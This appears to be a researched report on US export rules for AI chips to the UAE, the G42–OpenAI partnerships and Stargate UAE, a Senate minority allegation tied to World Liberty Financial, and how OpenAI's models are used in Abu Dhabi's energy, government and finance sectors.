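On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for some buyers of advanced AI chips in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists G42, Core42, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that may receive the chips without a licence. OpenAI, which had depended on Microsoft's data centres to serve the Gulf in 2023, could now import chips into the UAE in its own name.

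G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company would involve. A few days after it took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Such a sale could be a step towards meeting the condition, but it would not by itself make G42 a US company.

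Every end user of a licence-free shipment must still be an approved organisation, so G42 cannot use its exemption to import chips for an unapproved affiliate. Restrictions on dangerous uses and on blacklisted buyers also remain. But the government no longer reviews each sale to G42 in advance, so it gives up its best opportunity to attach new conditions. It is unclear whether the security requirements of November 2025 cover chips that G42 buys without a licence.

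Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, who now runs Core42, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the change and argued that it would strengthen AI security. The official explanation, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), was mainly about defence. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

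### The World Liberty Financial allegation

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee offered a different explanation for the administration's generosity. In 2026 their staff published *American National Security for Sale*, a report on Sheikh Tahnoon's investment in World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched the cryptocurrency company with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. The report is a partisan minority staff document that the full committee did not adopt.

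According to the report, an entity associated with the sheikh agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

A second deal followed in May 2025, the month of the preliminary chip understanding. World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, would use World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the dollars that back USD1. The staff cite a Bloomberg estimate that this could bring the Trump family about $30 million a year.

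The staff list ten government actions after the first investment that benefited the UAE. These actions include the cancellation of a Biden-era rule that would have capped the country's chip imports, the May 2025 understanding and the November 2025 authorisation for G42. The staff conclude that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

The evidence for the payments is much stronger than the evidence for the motive. The staff took the details of the stake mainly from a Wall Street Journal investigation, and the sums are specific enough for investigators to check. But the staff quote no official or document connecting the money with a decision about chips. They infer the connection from the order of events and from the people who took part in both.

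Other explanations fit the same events. The Biden administration had licensed chips for Microsoft's UAE site, but none for G42, before the sheikh bought his stake. Humain received the same authorisation as G42 on the same day, and the staff do not allege that Humain's owners bought into World Liberty. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its help against Iran could account for the 2026 rule. The payments could still have made officials more receptive to the UAE's requests. The strongest ground for suspicion is that the largest change in policy, direct sales to G42, benefited a company whose chairman had just paid the president's family.

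The staff report does not include a reply from the White House or G42. Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer in November 2026 that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty. The article is AI-generated and appeared on a cryptocurrency news site, so it is weak evidence of his exact words. Even if he knew nothing about the company's business, other officials may have known of the investment. G42 does not appear to have answered the charge publicly. Al Kaissi defended the July 2026 rule on security grounds.

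Under the same rule, the Commerce Department will "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called for commerce secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Testimony or internal records from his department could show why it singled out MGX.

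## Stargate UAE and the use of OpenAI's models since 2025

On 22 May 2025 G42, OpenAI and four other companies announced Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. It is part of the UAE–US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt data-centre project that the two governments had presented a week earlier, during President Trump's visit. G42, which in 2023 had agreed to sell products based on OpenAI's models and to support their use on Microsoft's cloud, was now to build a data centre that OpenAI would help to run.

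### Who builds it and who pays

G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. This division of labour comes from *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. The statement also names SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, as a partner without specifying its role.

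The partners expected the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the planned campus, to start operating in 2026. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand. By the same ratio, the first phase would need about 1 per cent of current demand.

Only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use the computing power of G42's campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The U.S. and UAE governments also promised to work together on stricter know-your-customer checks. These terms address the American fear that Chinese companies could use G42's machines remotely.

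It is less clear who finances the cluster. Neither the Emirati statement nor OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names a lender or gives the cost. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of the Abu Dhabi project at $30 billion.

The deal is also supposed to bring Emirati money to the United States. OpenAI described it as "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and the other in Stargate, its American data-centre programme. The White House said at the time that the UAE had promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. A consortium led by G42 is to make some of these investments. Neither OpenAI nor the Emirati statement gave a sum for the American investment, which makes it hard to check whether it matches the one in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources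 say*, a Reuters report by Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026), describes an exchange in which the UAE agreed to put money into Stargate's American sites and cut its AI ties with China, and gained access to Nvidia's chips in return.

### What changed after 2023

| | October 2023 partnership | May 2025 Stargate UAE agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Named partners | OpenAI and G42 | G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco |
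| Sectors | Finance, energy, healthcare and public services | Government, energy, healthcare, education and transport in OpenAI's list; the Emirati statement also names finance |
| Hosting | Microsoft's Azure | A cluster that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate |
| Role of governments | None announced | A US–UAE framework, with the US government closely involved in the agreement |

Microsoft was essential to the 2023 arrangement because OpenAI could use no other cloud. In January 2025, when OpenAI launched Stargate in the United States, Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the work before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025. The partners announced Stargate UAE between those two dates, so Microsoft presumably had a chance to supply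 the capacity, but it is unclear whether OpenAI offered it. Microsoft was still providing OpenAI's models from its own UAE data centres in November 2025.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the Emirati statement mentions the 2023 partnership. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build AI capacity in coordination with the US government. Both deals involve OpenAI and G42 and cover most of the same sectors, but the view that Stargate UAE extends the 2023 agreement is an inference from that overlap. The earlier deal probably made the later one easier to negotiate.

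### ChatGPT for the whole country

OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It said this would let people across the country use its technology, but people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, so it is unclear what the promise added. OpenAI set no start date and did not mention free subscriptions.

In November 2025 OpenAI said that its user base in the UAE had tripled within a year and that around 60 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 there used ChatGPT every week, according to Mid-East.Info's *OpenAI expands data residency to the United Arab Emirates*. These figures are consistent with wide access across the country, but also with people signing up on their own. It is unclear whether the partners ever launched a separate national scheme.

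OpenAI and G42 started work on a local version of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported in February that it would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials told him they were designing it for the country's government. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

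OpenAI makes such a version by training a finished model further, because training a new one would cost too much. The further training can bring out dialects already present in the original training text. This adjustment is a more concrete form of the adaptation to "the nuances of the region" that Altman had promised in 2023. Other people in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, but where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI planned to tell users that a restriction applied. Albergotti notes that such restrictions are hard to enforce because a model's answers are somewhat unpredictable and users can find ways around its rules.

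### Buildings, chips and the war with Iran

Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) had said that the first phase should be operational by the end of the year. Construction therefore seems to have kept roughly to schedule.

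The two finished buildings can handle requests only once the chips are installed, connected and tested and OpenAI's models are loaded. It is unclear how far this work has come. The chips that reportedly reached the UAE in May 2026 may have gone to another site. The buildings show that G42 can deliver its part of the project, but not yet that OpenAI is using it.

The partners kept this pace during a war. Stan reports that Iran named the site as a target. In *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that state-backed Emirati companies had kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting.

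On 11 September 2026 Cornwell and colleagues reported for Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the project, citing six people familiar with the matter, including a US official. Four of them said the single campus of ten square miles would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The authorities were also considering air defences and underground buildings. The report's sources were all anonymous, and it called the dispersal likely, although some headlines treated it as settled.

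If the UAE does spread the project across several sites, the change will mostly affect the 4.8 gigawatts that come after the first phase. Multiple sites would be harder to destroy in one attack, but the owners would have to guard each one against people who want to steal chips or copy model weights. Protecting the project from Iranian missiles could therefore make the security that the US government cares about more expensive.

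### Running the models inside the UAE

In November 2025, before the campus could provide local computing, OpenAI began to let business customers store their data in the UAE. In August 2026 it added "inference residency", which means that the chips that compute an answer are also in the country. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* notes that only the United States and Europe had this option before. An eligible bank in Abu Dhabi using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, could now have its prompts processed in the country, whereas in 2023 they would probably have gone abroad.

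The guarantee has limits. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, other processing, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF or routing a request, may still take place outside the country. If an employee's question triggers a web search, the search provider's own terms apply. The guarantee would therefore not be enough for a ministry that must keep all its processing in the country. Customers in the UAE can also choose between only two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and cannot generate images.

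OpenAI does not name the data centre. The service started about four months before the first campus buildings were reported complete, so it probably ran on chips elsewhere at first, perhaps at a Microsoft or G42 site.

### Energy and the ADNOC agreement

On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42, acting through its subsidiary Inception42. The agreement is the best-documented case so far of OpenAI and G42 jointly serving a large customer in one of the four sectors they named in 2023.

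ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's models will work with ADNOC's industrial data on computing infrastructure that G42 provides in the UAE. G42 thus supplies the computing itself, which its 2023 promise had not specified. It is unclear who controls access to the model weights on those machines.

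The first use is to plan the development of oil and gas fields. Engineers decide where to drill, how many wells to sink and what equipment to install by comparing the cost and output of many combinations. ADNOC expects the agents to produce a complete plan in hours instead of months. Software that can compare combinations without pause could plausibly save a great deal of time. But ADNOC made this forecast before deploying the system, and it covers only the time needed to produce a plan. Experts will remain responsible for major decisions and will need time to check a plan before the company spends billions on it.

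Later, agents are to connect production, refining, sales and trading. They would analyse demand, prices and profit margins before ADNOC pumps the oil, so that traders' knowledge could influence decisions at the well. The agreement also includes cybersecurity work and employee training. The companies have not disclosed the agreement's value or when the system will start.

ADNOC may have used OpenAI's models before. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Planned Three Uses for OpenAI Models in ENERGYai Program* (2026) describes an earlier AI programme that was to use them in three energy operations. AIQ, an Abu Dhabi AI company, later announced a three-year, $340 million contract that covered the programme, but the announcement did not name any OpenAI models, so it does not confirm that they were used.

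### Government

The best evidence that OpenAI's models are in regular use comes from Abu Dhabi's food imports. The emirate's government and OpenAI launched Machine-Readable Government on the day of the ADNOC signing, when its first pilot was already running at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that an Abu Dhabi official had said the work with OpenAI began in early 2026.

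The government first converts policies and regulations into a form that software can check. When an importer applies for a permit, the system checks the application against these rules and gives an official its assessment, with a link to the clause behind each result. The official makes the final decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the models run on chips in the UAE through OpenAI's local inference service.

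A language model can produce a convincing but wrong answer, and the link to the clause lets an official catch the mistake, but only if the official reads the clause. Abu Dhabi wants to cut routine approvals from days to minutes, which will put pressure on staff to accept the system's assessments quickly. The official text, published in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not give an error rate or the number of applications the pilot has handled.

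According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026), the system is not meant to decide on its own in high-stakes areas or in cases that materially affect people's rights or access to essential services. The government owns the data, and nobody may train AI models on it. G42 is also involved through Inception42, which works on the food-import pilot.

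Abu Dhabi plans to extend the system to construction permits, business licences, procurement and other areas, and to connect it to TAMM, a platform with more than 1,200 public and private services. CairoScene also mentions active uses in 40 government entities. These may not all depend on OpenAI's models, so the food-import pilot remains the best-supported example.

### Finance, healthcare and education

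In finance, Mubadala signed an agreement with OpenAI and Inception42 in the same week. The sovereign fund wants to use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. Middle East AI News lists Mubadala and Tabby, a financial technology start-up in Dubai, among the organisations that OpenAI named as users in November 2025. So OpenAI has financial customers in the UAE, but these two are not the banks one would expect from the 2023 announcement. First Abu Dhabi Bank agreed to use a Core42 product, but there is no evidence that the product runs on OpenAI's models. It is also unclear whether Tabby bought its access through G42.

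Of the four sectors, healthcare has the least evidence of use. The 2023 and 2025 announcements both mentioned it, but no hospital or health authority is among the users OpenAI named or the organisations that signed in November 2026. Hospitals may be using the models without publicity. But health records are especially sensitive, and local inference became available only in August 2026, which could explain a late start.

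Education was not one of the 2023 partnership's sectors, but it has more named users of OpenAI's models than healthcare does. The universities using them include Khalifa University, NYU Abu Dhabi, UAE University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

OpenAI and Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to spread the use of AI in government, companies and education. OpenAI contributes its models and engineers, while Inception42 contributes its own AI products and consultants who help organisations adopt them. This agreement resembles the 2023 partnership more than Stargate UAE does, because G42 again adapts OpenAI's models for local customers. Gulf News reproduces the official account of the agreement, which does not mention the 2023 partnership. The 2023 announcement did not specify a term.

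### Abu Dhabi's money in OpenAI

Abu Dhabi also owns part of OpenAI through MGX, which joined the company's funding round in October 2024. A year later MGX took part in a secondary share sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, as Albergotti reports. The money from a secondary sale goes to existing shareholders, such as employees, rather than to the company. MGX was also among the first investors in the American Stargate venture, with SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle.

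Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, which builds OpenAI's Abu Dhabi data centre and helps sell OpenAI's models, and MGX, which is associated with him, owns OpenAI shares. These ties give Abu Dhabi a reason to protect OpenAI's technology, since a leak would reduce the value of its investment. They also give OpenAI a reason to accommodate requests from G42 or the government, such as a request for a chatbot that follows an official line.

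Albergotti wrote in February 2026 that Emirati capital could again prove crucial as Altman sought a further $50 billion. In November, Lee (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a possible financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.
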